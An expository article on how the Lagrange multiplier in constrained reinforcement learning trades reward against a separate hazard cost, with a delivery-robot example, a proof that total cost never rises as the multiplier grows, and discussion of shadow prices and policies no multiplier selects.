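# How the Lagrange multiplier moves a reward-maximising agent away from hazardous actions, and what it does at zero and at infinity

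## What the multiplier is and what it weighs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent's situation changes and it receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy (π) is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random. The return (R) of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Many authors discount rewards more the later they come, but the example below uses plain totals. Training searches for a policy with a high return.

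A reward-maximising agent avoids danger only if danger happens to lower its reward. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore add a second signal, the cost, which counts hazardous events. C is the expected total cost of a policy, and an action is hazardous if it raises C compared with another available action. The Lagrange multiplier (λ), a number that is zero or larger, sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost.

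The meaning of one unit of cost depends on the task. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced a suite of simulated robot tasks. By default, the cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe (entering a marked danger area, touching a fragile vase, pressing a wrong button) and 0 otherwise. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), mixes such yes-or-no costs with graded ones. A robot that breaks a speed limit incurs a flat cost, while one that rises above a permitted height incurs a cost that grows with the excess.

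### Budget and penalty

A designer can tell the agent about hazard in two ways. One is to set a budget d, the largest expected cost she will accept, and to ask for the best policy within it:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

This is the constrained problem, usually formalised as a constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman wrote a book on the subject in 1999, and its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that the available policies include ones that choose actions at random. Without a constraint, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

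The other way is to name no budget and have the agent maximise the penalised objective, R − λC. A single expression, the Lagrangian, connects the two:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d) = R(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi) + \lambda d$$

Once λ and d are fixed, the last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores highest. The budget d therefore matters only when choosing λ.

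The penalised objective also works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) subtract λ times the cost c from the reward r at each step. If reward and cost are discounted in the same way, the expected total of r − λc equals R − λC, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

In this example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a yard. It earns reward for prompt delivery and incurs a cost of 1 for every metre it drives through the part of the yard where people walk. It can choose from six routes. The reckless route weaves among the pedestrians and arrives no sooner than the straight one. "Parked" means the robot stays where it is and delivers nothing.

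| Route | R | C | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 20 | 9 | 11 | −7 |
| Straight | 20 | 4 | **16** | 8 |
| Clipped corner | 15 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Edge | 14 | 1 | 13 | **11** |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot drives straight across at λ = 1 but keeps to the edge at λ = 3, where the direct route scores worse than staying parked.

A designer could instead set a budget of d = 1. Only the edge, the detour and the parked robot stay within it, and the edge has the highest return of the three, so a budget of 1 and a weight of 3 lead to the same route here. Including the constant λd would add 3 to every entry in the last column without changing their order. If the designer had guessed λ = 1 instead of setting a budget, she would have got the straight route, which uses four times the budget she intended.

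### Why hazard has a signal of its own

At a fixed λ the agent maximises a single weighted reward, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows by reordering the terms. A designer could have written that reward directly, and the agent would behave the same way. Any advantage of keeping two separate signals must therefore lie in what the designer has to know in advance and what she can check afterwards.

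Ray and colleagues argue for keeping the cost of hazards separate from the reward. Safety engineers state requirements as hazards to avoid, and nobody has a formula that turns such a requirement into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that produces safe behaviour by the end of training does not address safety during training. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both.

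OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, illustrates the first point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Reckless driving is profitable if the designer fixes the fine and the trips pay well enough. She can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let training raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

Another argument concerns accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that raising a budget visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes it just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They limit the claim to non-negotiable requirements, and grant that a plain penalty may better describe the problem when it involves a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold.

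*ROSARL* (2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function and that designers should put their effort into one better reward. Ray and colleagues concede part of this. They acknowledge the criticism that a mistake in the cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward does, and reply only with the conjecture that separate signals may be easier to learn and reuse. But the remedy in *ROSARL* is a penalty large enough to minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states, and somebody still has to label those states. Using a single reward removes the need to choose a budget, which suits a hazard that should be as rare as possible but helps less where some rate of minor accidents is acceptable.

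### Three meanings of λ

Papers use the same symbol, λ, for a weight fixed by hand, a multiplier that changes during training, and the optimal multiplier of a given problem. Many confusing statements about "the effect of λ" come from not distinguishing these three meanings.

A fixed weight is a number that the designer picks before training and does not change. The agent is trained only on the penalised objective, so nothing guarantees that the resulting cost will meet a budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots controlled by vision-language-action models, argues that a fixed weight can still favour a high-reward run that breaks the intended budget. Finding a weight that meets a budget takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues replicate an example in which half of a neural network's parameters must be forced to zero, and the search for a weight took seven full runs. A well-chosen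 fixed weight can still do well. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, a fixed penalty reached nearly zero cost on one task and earned the highest reward of all the methods that stayed within the safety threshold.

With an adjusted multiplier, the designer picks the cost limit d instead of λ. A rule raises λ while the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost is below d. A fixed weight is the special case in which the rule's step size is zero. The value of λ at any point in training is a by-product of this rule and is not necessarily optimal. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that λ can drift away from the optimal value even if it starts there, because each round of training only partly optimises the policy.

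The optimal multiplier, λ*, is determined by the problem and its budget rather than chosen as a setting, and it exists whether or not anyone trains an agent. It is the λ that minimises the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. For the robot with d = 1, this highest value is 16 + 1 = 17 at λ = 1 and 11 + 3 = 14 at λ = 3. It can never fall below the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget has C ≤ d and so loses nothing from the term −λ(C − d). That best return is 14, so λ = 3 is optimal for this budget. Some neighbouring values are also optimal, because the robot has only a handful of routes.

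Economists call λ* a shadow price. If R*(d) is the best return attainable within budget d, then in a smooth problem

$$\lambda^* = \frac{dR^*(d)}{dd}$$

which is the extra return from one more unit of budget. *Duality in Optimization* (2026), a visual tutorial, describes it as how much the objective could shift if the binding constraint were looser. A miniature case in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the arithmetic easy to follow, though it minimises where the robot maximises. The task is to make x² as small as possible while keeping x at 1 or above. With a price λ on falling short, the quantity to minimise is x² + λ(1 − x), which is lowest at x = λ/2, and the price that brings x to exactly 1 is λ* = 2. Now loosen the limit from 1 to 0.9. The best value falls from 1 to 0.81, a gain of 0.19, close to the 2 × 0.1 that the price predicts. *CLAUSE* (2025), on a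 system that answers questions from a knowledge graph under limits on time and text, reads its multipliers the same way: the one on the text budget is the gain in accuracy from one more token, the small chunk of text that a language model processes.

A budget that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) states that λ* is zero if the highest-cost policy fits the budget and positive if it does not. The second claim does not hold in general. If the robot has a budget of 5, the reckless route exceeds it with a cost of 9, but the straight route earns the same return of 20 at a cost of 4. A larger budget would not increase the return, so λ* is zero. The correct condition is that λ* is zero if at least one of the highest-return policies fits the budget, and positive if none does.

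Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that maximising the penalised objective at λ* is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. This holds if ties between policies are handled carefully, but nobody knows λ* beforehand. The λ* reported in an experimental table is usually an estimate, and in their study it is the best of 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the agents they trained at that estimate had an average cost of 11.39.

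### Units

λ is measured in reward per unit of cost, so its value must change when the designer changes either scale if the robot's behaviour is to stay the same. Suppose she measures the robot's driving in decimetres instead of metres. Every cost figure becomes ten times larger, so she must divide λ by ten. The edge route now has a cost of 10, and its score is still 14 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. If she forgets and keeps λ = 3, the edge route scores −16 and the robot takes the detour, though nothing in the yard has changed. Changing the reward scale moves λ in the same direction as the rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged and multiplies λ* by that constant.

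A value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the task. Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own", whereas a budget is in the same units as the cost, so a designer can read it directly. The same λ can have different effects even when two tasks define cost the same way. Tessler and colleagues trained several simulated robots with the same kind of cost, the average torque in the motors, and the same limit of 25%. A weight of 0.1 brought the two-legged "half-cheetah" down to about 14% torque, but its reward fell to −0.4, from 2,989.5 without a penalty. With the same weight, the humanoid robot stayed above the limit at 28.5%. Whether a weight is heavy depends on how much reward the agent can gain per unit of cost in that task, and the range between too light and too heavy can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Joshua Achiam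 and three co-authors found that on one task, agents trained with a penalty of 1 ran up massive costs, while those trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

It often helps to divide the penalised objective by 1 + λ:

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda} = (1 - u)\,R - u\,C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the best policy stays the same. The cost weight u is 0 at λ = 0, 1/2 at λ = 1 and 3/4 at λ = 3, and it approaches 1 as λ grows without limit. Stooke and colleagues use this form because, with a large λ, the undivided objective can produce training steps so big that learning becomes unstable.

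The rescaled weight u still depends on the units of measurement, so u = 0.75 does not mean "three quarters safety". With the yard in decimetres, the same behaviour corresponds to λ = 0.3, and u drops from 0.75 to about 0.23. To get a weight with a steadier meaning, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost term by a factor β, the ratio of the strength of the reward's pull on the policy to that of the cost's pull, so that λ = 1 always means an equal pull from each. In a representative task, learning then went almost identically with rewards at a tenth of their normal size, at their normal size and at ten times their normal size. But β changes during training, and the weight on a unit of cost is then λβ, not λ.

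## Why a larger multiplier lowers total cost

Suppose an agent has a single decision to make and only two actions to choose from. The hazardous action earns a reward $r_h$ and incurs a cost $c_h$. The safer one earns $r_s$ and incurs a smaller cost, $c_s$. The agent compares $r_h - \lambda c_h$ with $r_s - \lambda c_s$, and rearranging shows that it takes the safer action when

$$\lambda > \frac{r_h - r_s}{c_h - c_s}$$

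The fraction on the right is the switching ratio, the extra reward that the hazard brings per unit of extra cost. The delivery robot's straight route brings 6 more reward and 3 more cost than the edge route, so the ratio is 2. That is why the robot drove straight at λ = 1 and kept to the edge at λ = 3. At λ = 2 the two routes tie. If a hazard brings no extra reward, its ratio is zero or negative, and any positive λ rules it out.

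A choice between two actions can switch only once as λ rises. Each further unit of λ lowers the hazardous action's score by $c_h$ and the safer action's score by the smaller amount $c_s$, so once the safer action is ahead, its lead keeps growing. With a third action or a second decision, the agent's choice of a particular action can change more than once, but the total cost still never rises as λ increases.

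### Several decisions in a row

In a longer task, an action also affects what the agent can do afterwards. Let $Q_R(x,a)$ be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation x and follows its policy from then on, and let $Q_C(x,a)$ be the expected total cost of doing the same. Expected totals add up, so the penalised value of the action is

$$Q_\lambda(x,a) = Q_R(x,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(x,a)$$

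An agent that acts optimally from every situation takes an action with the highest penalised value. The switching ratio still applies if $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ replace the immediate reward and cost, as long as the agent's later behaviour stays the same.

But later behaviour usually changes with λ. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied systems whose next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. In their setting, the agent picks the action that maximises

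$$r(x,a) - \lambda\, c(x,a) + \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\, h_\lambda(y)$$

where P is the probability of moving to state y and $h_\lambda(y)$ measures how good it is to carry on from there. (They work with long-run averages per step, so h compares each state with a fixed reference state.) The multiplier enters this expression twice. It is the weight on the immediate cost, and it also affects $h_\lambda$, because the worth of a later state depends on what an agent with that λ would do on reaching it.

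In some problems λ affects the choice of action only through later states. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) describes a controller that chooses between two actions at each step and tries to keep a penalised cost low. The immediate cost is a number s that describes the current state, plus λ whenever s is below a threshold. This cost is the same for both actions, which differ only in the states they tend to lead to. A switching ratio built from immediate rewards and costs would therefore be zero over zero and could not be used to explain the controller's choice.

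The effect of λ is hard to trace action by action because both action values can change whenever λ does. Comparing whole policies avoids this problem.

### The proof

Take a multiplier λ and a larger one, μ. Let $R_\lambda$ and $C_\lambda$ be the return and cost of a policy that is optimal at λ, and let $R_\mu$ and $C_\mu$ be those of a policy that is optimal at μ. At its own multiplier, each policy scores at least as well as the other:

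$$R_\lambda - \lambda C_\lambda \;\ge\; R_\mu - \lambda C_\mu$$

$$R_\mu - \mu C_\mu \;\ge\; R_\lambda - \mu C_\lambda$$

Now add the two inequalities. Both returns appear on both sides and cancel, and the remaining terms rearrange to

$$(\mu - \lambda)\,(C_\lambda - C_\mu) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first factor is positive because μ is larger than λ, so the second can't be negative. Hence $C_\mu \le C_\lambda$, which means that a larger multiplier can't raise the cost.

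The return cannot rise either. The first inequality is the same as

$$R_\lambda - R_\mu \;\ge\; \lambda\,(C_\lambda - C_\mu)$$

and the right-hand side is a product of two numbers that are zero or larger.

The robot's scores match this arithmetic. At λ = 1 the straight route scores 16 and the edge 13, while at λ = 3 the straight route scores 8 and the edge 11. The two higher scores add up to 27 and the two lower scores to 21. The difference of 6 equals (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), the gap between the multipliers times the gap between the costs.

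Raising the multiplier cannot increase the total cost, but it may leave it unchanged. The robot's best route has a total cost of 4 at every λ strictly between 0 and 2, so raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the robot no safer. Two policies that are both optimal at the same λ may have different total costs, and the proof does not determine which one the agent picks. It does guarantee that, whichever one the agent picks, no policy that is optimal at a larger λ has a higher total cost.

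In Lemma 3.1 of their 1985 paper, Beutler and Ross proved that, for their controlled Markov chains, the best penalised value, the return and the cost never increase as the multiplier grows. The best value can't rise because costs are never negative, so a larger multiplier can't improve any policy's score. They assume a finite number of states, one of which the agent can reach from every other state under any fixed deterministic rule. These assumptions ensure that an optimal policy exists at each λ and that its averages don't depend on where the system starts. The two inequalities above don't rely on these assumptions.

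### Why the kind of policy does not matter

The proof above doesn't require the set of policies to be convex, because it compares only two policies. Many results about Lagrange multipliers do assume convexity, which means that a set contains everything between any two of its members. The proof holds whether the agent chooses from six routes, every neural network of a given size, or a list of handwritten rules.

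An exercise in Neely's lecture notes *Network Optimization* (2014) makes a good test of this result. It has five isolated points, each with two numbers that the designer wants to keep small: (1, 4), (2.8, 4.1), (2.5, 2.9), (3.5, 1.5) and (3, 1). If the first number is the cost and the second is the lost reward, the best point without a penalty is (3, 1). It stays best until the multiplier reaches 1.5, where it ties with (1, 4). Above 1.5, (1, 4) is best. The cost drops from 3 to 1 and the lost reward rises from 1 to 4, as the proof requires, even though the set is not convex.

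Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) used multipliers to maximise any real-valued objective "over any set whatever", before they were used this way in reinforcement learning. Brooks and Geoffrion restate his main theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966). Applied to policies, it means that a policy which is optimal at λ has the highest return of all policies that cost no more than it does. An agent trained perfectly at any λ has therefore also solved a constrained problem whose budget equals the agent's own cost.

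Half of the monotonicity result follows directly from Everett's theorem. If the policy at μ costs no more than the policy at λ, it can't have a higher return, because the policy at λ has the highest return of any policy that costs the same or less. Proving the other half, that cost cannot rise as the multiplier increases, requires comparing the two policies at both multipliers.

Everett also called the method "fail-safe", because any solution it finds is a true solution. *Letters to the Editor* (1965), in the journal that had published his article, disputed this for simple problems in which only the objective lacks convexity. Each penalised problem is easy to solve, but the letter's author saw no way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation of the desired solution. The complaint is fair, since a designer who needs a cost of exactly 2 may find that no multiplier produces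 it. But a larger multiplier still never produces a higher cost than a smaller one.

The proof assumes that a best policy exists and that the agent finds it. Brooks and Geoffrion noticed that Everett had made the first assumption without stating it. A best policy is guaranteed to exist if the set of options is closed and bounded and the objectives are continuous. Without such a condition, there may be no best option. For example, if an agent earns more the closer it drives to a wall but earns nothing if it touches the wall, it can always earn more by stopping slightly closer.

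The proof only requires each policy to have a fixed value of R and a fixed value of C, so these don't have to be averages. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) covers the case where the designer is unsure how the robot's surroundings behave. It replaces the return with the lowest return over a range of possible environments, and the cost with the highest cost over the same range. The same two inequalities apply, so a larger multiplier cannot increase the worst-case cost of the optimal policy.

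The result about cost can also hold when the objective has extra terms. For example, training methods often add a bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy. If the size of the bonus doesn't depend on λ, the bonus can count as part of R, and the cost still cannot rise as λ increases. The guarantee about return then applies to the return plus the bonus, so the return alone could rise.

### When training falls short of the best policy

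No training method reliably finds the best policy. Suppose the policy trained at λ scores at most ε₁ below the best score at λ, and the policy trained at μ scores at most ε₂ below the best score at μ. Each inequality in the proof then holds up to that allowance:

$$R_\lambda - \lambda C_\lambda \;\ge\; R_\mu - \lambda C_\mu - \varepsilon_1$$

$$R_\mu - \mu C_\mu \;\ge\; R_\lambda - \mu C_\lambda - \varepsilon_2$$

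Adding them as before and dividing by μ − λ gives

$$C_\mu - C_\lambda \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The cost can therefore rise by at most the combined shortfall divided by the difference between the two multipliers. By the same steps, the return can rise by at most (με₁ + λε₂)/(μ − λ).

No smaller bound would hold in general, because a badly trained robot's cost can rise by the full amount this one allows. Suppose the robot takes the edge at λ = 1, scoring 13 instead of the possible 16, and drives straight at λ = 3, scoring 8 instead of 11. It falls short by 3 each time, so the bound is (3 + 3)/(3 − 1) = 3, and its cost rises by 3, from 1 to 4.

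The bound is tighter when the two weights are further apart, because the gap between them is in the denominator. With a shortfall of 0.5 at each weight, an agent trained at λ = 3 can incur at most 0.5 units more cost than one trained at λ = 1. If the weights are 1 and 1.1, the bound is 10, which is more than the cost of the robot's worst route and so doesn't rule out any possible increase. The effect of λ is therefore easier to test with weights that are well apart.

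A very large μ doesn't shrink the bound to zero, though, because the same excess cost lowers the score more as the weight grows. Suppose the agent at λ is optimal, while the agent at μ matches the optimal return for its weight but incurs δ more cost than the optimal agent would. Its score is then μδ too low, and its cost can exceed the first agent's by at most μδ/(μ − λ). This bound is 2δ when μ is twice λ, and it falls towards δ as μ grows.

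The bound also gives a minimum for the combined shortfall: if the measured cost is k higher at μ than at λ, and the measurement is accurate, the two shortfalls must add up to at least k(μ − λ). Shortfalls usually can't be measured directly, because nobody knows the best attainable score. But a cost curve that rises with λ proves that training failed somewhere along it.

The theorem compares two finished policies, each optimised for its own weight, so it doesn't apply to different points in a single run that adjusts the multiplier. In such a run, the update rule raises λ when the cost is above the budget, so a high λ and a high cost can easily appear together. The policy at that moment may be far from optimal for the current λ.

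### A hazardous action that becomes more common

A larger multiplier can make a particular hazardous action more frequent, even though it cannot raise total cost. This can happen with only two decisions. Suppose an agent at a fork can cross a bridge or take a road. Crossing the bridge ends the trip, with a return of 3 and a cost of 1. If the agent takes the road, it then chooses how fast to drive. Speeding gives a return of 6 and a cost of 3 for the whole trip, while driving slowly gives a return of 1 and a cost of 0.

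| Plan | R | C | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.75 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, speeding | 6 | 3 | **3** | 0.75 | −3 |
| Bridge | 3 | 1 | 2 | **1.25** | 0 |
| Road, slowly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Speeding and crossing the bridge score equally when 6 − 3λ = 3 − λ, at λ = 1.5. Crossing the bridge and driving slowly score equally when 3 − λ = 1, at λ = 2. The agent therefore speeds along the road when λ is below 1.5, crosses the bridge when it is between 1.5 and 2, and drives slowly when it is above 2. As λ rises, the agent's total cost falls from 3 to 1 to 0 and its return falls from 6 to 3 to 1, which is consistent with the proof.

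Crossing the bridge is a hazardous action, since the agent could take the road slowly and incur no cost. Yet the agent never crosses the bridge at λ = 1 and crosses it on every trip at λ = 1.75. If the designer's incident reports covered only the bridge, the heavier penalty would seem to have made the agent more dangerous. The cost of the first decision alone also goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as λ increases.

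The action values explain the reversal. Once on the road, the agent speeds if 6 − 3λ exceeds 1, that is, if λ is below 5/3. In that range, taking the road leads to a cost of 3, so the bridge is the safer turning. Above 5/3, the agent would drive slowly on the road and incur no cost, so the bridge becomes the more hazardous turning, although the bridge itself has not changed. The agent still crosses the bridge until λ = 2, because crossing earns 2 more than driving slowly and adds 1 unit of cost.

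A general formula connects single actions to totals. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) expresses the difference in expected cost between two policies by combining the advantage function of one with the occupation measure of the other. In symbols,

$$C(\pi') - C(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} d_{\pi'}(x,a)\,\big[\,Q_C^{\pi}(x,a) - V_C^{\pi}(x)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much more cost the agent incurs on average by taking action a in situation x and then following π than by following π from the start. The occupation measure $d_{\pi'}$ is how often the agent is in x and takes a when it follows π′.

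Let π be a policy that crosses the bridge but would drive slowly if it were on the road, and let π′ be a policy that takes the road and speeds. The total cost from the fork is 1 under π and 3 under π′. Turning onto the road and then following π would cost 0, so the turn changes the cost by −1. Speeding instead of driving slowly then adds 3. The two changes sum to 2, which is the difference between the total costs. The turn would lower the total cost if the agent then followed π, but π′ speeds after the turn, so its total cost is higher.

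An auditor checking whether a heavier penalty worked should therefore look at total cost first. Counts of individual actions help explain how the total changed, but a rise in one of them is not evidence that the penalty failed.

### The multiplier as a price

Let V(λ) be the best attainable value of R − λC. For any one policy, R − λC plotted against λ is a straight line that starts at R and falls at rate C. V(λ) is the highest of these lines at each λ. *Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control with a Baseline Performance Guarantee* (2014) uses this to show that V is a convex function of λ, so its rate of decline can only shrink or stay the same as λ grows.

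The rate at which it falls is the cost of the policy that is currently optimal. To see why, raise λ by a small amount η. Beutler and Ross put the change in the best value between two limits:

$$-\eta\, C_\lambda \;\le\; V(\lambda + \eta) - V(\lambda) \;\le\; -\eta\, C_{\lambda+\eta}$$

The left-hand limit holds because the agent can always keep its old policy, whose score drops by exactly ηC_λ. The right-hand limit holds because the new policy was already available at the old multiplier, where its score was ηC_{λ+η} higher. If η shrinks and the cost doesn't jump at that λ, the two limits meet, and

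$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda} = -C_\lambda$$

Comparing the two limits also gives $C_{\lambda+\eta} \le C_\lambda$, a second proof that the cost cannot rise.

In the bridge example, V falls from 3 at λ = 1 to 2.7 at λ = 1.1. This fall of 0.3 is the change in λ times the current cost of 3, and the agent could not have made it smaller by changing its policy. Over a larger increase in λ, the total fall is the sum of each cost times the range of λ over which it applies. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the cost is 3 for the first 1.5 units of λ and 1 for the last half unit, so V falls by 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, from 6 to 1.

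Beutler and Ross show that this derivative exists at almost every λ in their setting. Milgrom and Segal prove the general version, which economists call an envelope theorem, in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2002). They show that the formula holds wherever the best value has a derivative, without requiring convexity or any other structure in the set of choices.

A designer could use the formula to check trained agents by plotting the score R − λC against λ and comparing the slope with the measured cost. A mismatch too large to be noise would show that the agents aren't optimal. A match would be weaker evidence that they are, because Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which roughly means that small adjustments bring no gain. For example, a robot that stays parked at every λ always scores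 0, so its slope and cost are both 0, and it passes the test even though it delivers no parcels.

When the designer sets a budget d, the Lagrangian has an extra term λd, and its slope in λ becomes d − C. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* derives the same expression for worst-case costs. The optimal multiplier minimises the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach, so training should move λ against this slope, raising it when C exceeds d and lowering it when C is below d. The rule for an adjusted multiplier does this.

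These results are why economists think of λ as a price. The agent can take on as much hazard as it likes, but it pays λ units of reward per unit of cost, or λC in total. A small increase in λ raises that total by C per unit of increase. After a large increase, the agent takes on less hazard, or at least no more. Economists use the same argument as the proof above to show that a firm doesn't buy more of an input when only that input's price rises.

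The two inequalities also show how much the agent gives up for the safety it gains. If the costs at λ and μ differ,

$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{R_\lambda - R_\mu}{C_\lambda - C_\mu} \;\le\; \mu$$

so the reward lost per unit of cost removed always lies between the old price and the new one. When λ goes from 1 to 1.75 in the bridge example, the agent loses 3 units of reward and avoids 2 units of cost, a rate of 1.5. A designer who doubles the weight from 2 to 4 knows before training that an optimal agent will give up at least 2 and at most 4 units of reward for each unit of cost it avoids. She doesn't know how many units it will avoid, and it may be none.

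The same relation holds in a smooth problem, without jumps. One of the worked examples in Neely can be recast as an agent that chooses how much care e to take, from 0 to 1. Care reduces the return to −e² and lowers the cost to 1 − e. The best choice is e = λ/2 until λ reaches 2, where the cost is zero and raising λ further changes nothing. At λ = 1 the cost is 0.5 and the return is −0.25. At λ = 1.1 the cost is 0.45 and the return is −0.3025. The agent gives up 0.0525 of reward to avoid 0.05 of cost, or 1.05 units of reward per unit of cost, which lies between the two values of λ.

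The multiplier λ at which the agent chooses a given cost is also the shadow price of a budget of that size, meaning the rate at which the best return rises as the budget grows. With a budget of 0.5, the best return here is −0.25, and increasing the budget slightly raises it at a rate of 1 per unit. This matches the multiplier, since the agent chooses a cost of 0.5 when λ = 1.

Interpreting λ as a price assumes a single agent whose rewards and costs don't depend on how other agents respond to it. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* (2007), by the economist Michael Caputo, traces this interpretation to the envelope theorem for a single optimising agent and argues that it fails when agents interact strategically. The monotonicity proof would fail there too. If two robots share the yard and the second changes its route whenever the first does, a given route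 no longer has a fixed return and cost. The inequalities at λ and μ then compare routes under different traffic patterns, so adding them no longer cancels the returns.

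## Where behaviour jumps, and which trade-offs no multiplier selects

Each of the delivery robot's six routes has a score that is linear in λ. The straight route scores 20 − 4λ, the edge 14 − λ, and the detour 8 whatever λ is. The robot's breakpoints are λ = 2, where the straight route and the edge tie, and λ = 6, where the edge and the detour tie. None of the other three routes is best at any λ above zero.

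| Range of λ | Best route | R | C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | Straight | 20 | 4 | 20 − 4λ |
| Between 2 and 6 | Edge | 14 | 1 | 14 − λ |
| Above 6 | Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A graph of the best score against λ has three straight pieces. The score falls steeply from 20 at λ = 0 to 12 at λ = 2, then more gently to 8 at λ = 6, and stays flat after that. It changes continuously even where the robot's behaviour jumps. Between λ = 1.9 and λ = 2.1, the cost drops from 4 to 1 and the return from 20 to 14.

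Every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has steps like these. It has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal at each λ, so the best score always lies on one of finitely many lines. Choosing randomly among policies doesn't smooth the steps, because a mixture scores the average of its policies and so can't score higher than the best of them. The cost of the optimal policy never rises as λ increases, so there are fewer breakpoints than there are different costs among the deterministic policies. But ten situations with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, about a million, so there can still be many breakpoints, and the steps may be too small to notice. A smooth response requires a continuous range of options, such as how much care the agent takes.

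### The route that is never best

No multiplier selects the clipped corner, which has a return of 15 and a cost of 2, although it is a sensible compromise between the other two routes. The straight route has a higher return but also a higher cost, and the edge has a lower cost but also a lower return. The clipped corner outscores the edge only if 15 − 2λ > 14 − λ, which requires λ below 1, and the straight route only if 15 − 2λ > 20 − 4λ, which requires λ above 2.5. It comes closest to winning at λ = 2, where it scores 11 and the other two routes each score 12.

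A plot shows why, with each route as a point, cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. Routes with the same penalised score s lie on the line R = s + λC, which has slope λ. A higher score moves this line up, so the best route is the last point it touches as it slides upwards. The line joining the edge at (1, 14) to the straight route at (4, 20) has a height of 16 at a cost of 2, which is 1 above the clipped corner. Any line of slope λ through the clipped corner therefore has the edge or the straight route above it, so the clipped corner never has the highest score.

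In general, a policy is optimal at some λ if and only if no mixture of policies has a higher return at the same or lower cost. On a plot of return against cost, these policies lie on the upper boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, up to where the return stops rising.

The clipped corner narrowly fails this test. If it earned 17 instead of 15, it would lie above the joining line and would be the best route for every λ between 1.5 and 3. Because it earns only 15, no λ makes it the best route. A designer could train a thousand robots with values of λ from 0 to 10 and wrongly conclude that the yard has no route with a cost of 2.

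### A budget of 2

Suppose the designer sets a budget of d = 2. The best single route within it is the clipped corner, with a return of 15. But the robot can do better if it chooses at random before each trip, taking the straight route with probability 1/3 and the edge with probability 2/3:

$$C = \tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 2, \qquad R = \tfrac13 \cdot 20 + \tfrac23 \cdot 14 = 16$$

As the probability of going straight rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the line from the edge route to the straight route. Mixtures of all six routes fill the polygon around the six points, so the attainable pairs of cost and return now form a convex set instead of six isolated points.

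Mixtures also close the duality gap, which is the difference between the best return within the budget and the lowest upper limit that the Lagrangian sets on it. With d = 2, the highest value of the Lagrangian is the best score plus 2λ, and no return within the budget can exceed this. The limit is lowest at λ = 2, where it equals 12 + 4 = 16. The robot's best return within the budget is 15 if it must stick to one route, which leaves a gap of 1, but mixing routes raises it to 16 and closes the gap.

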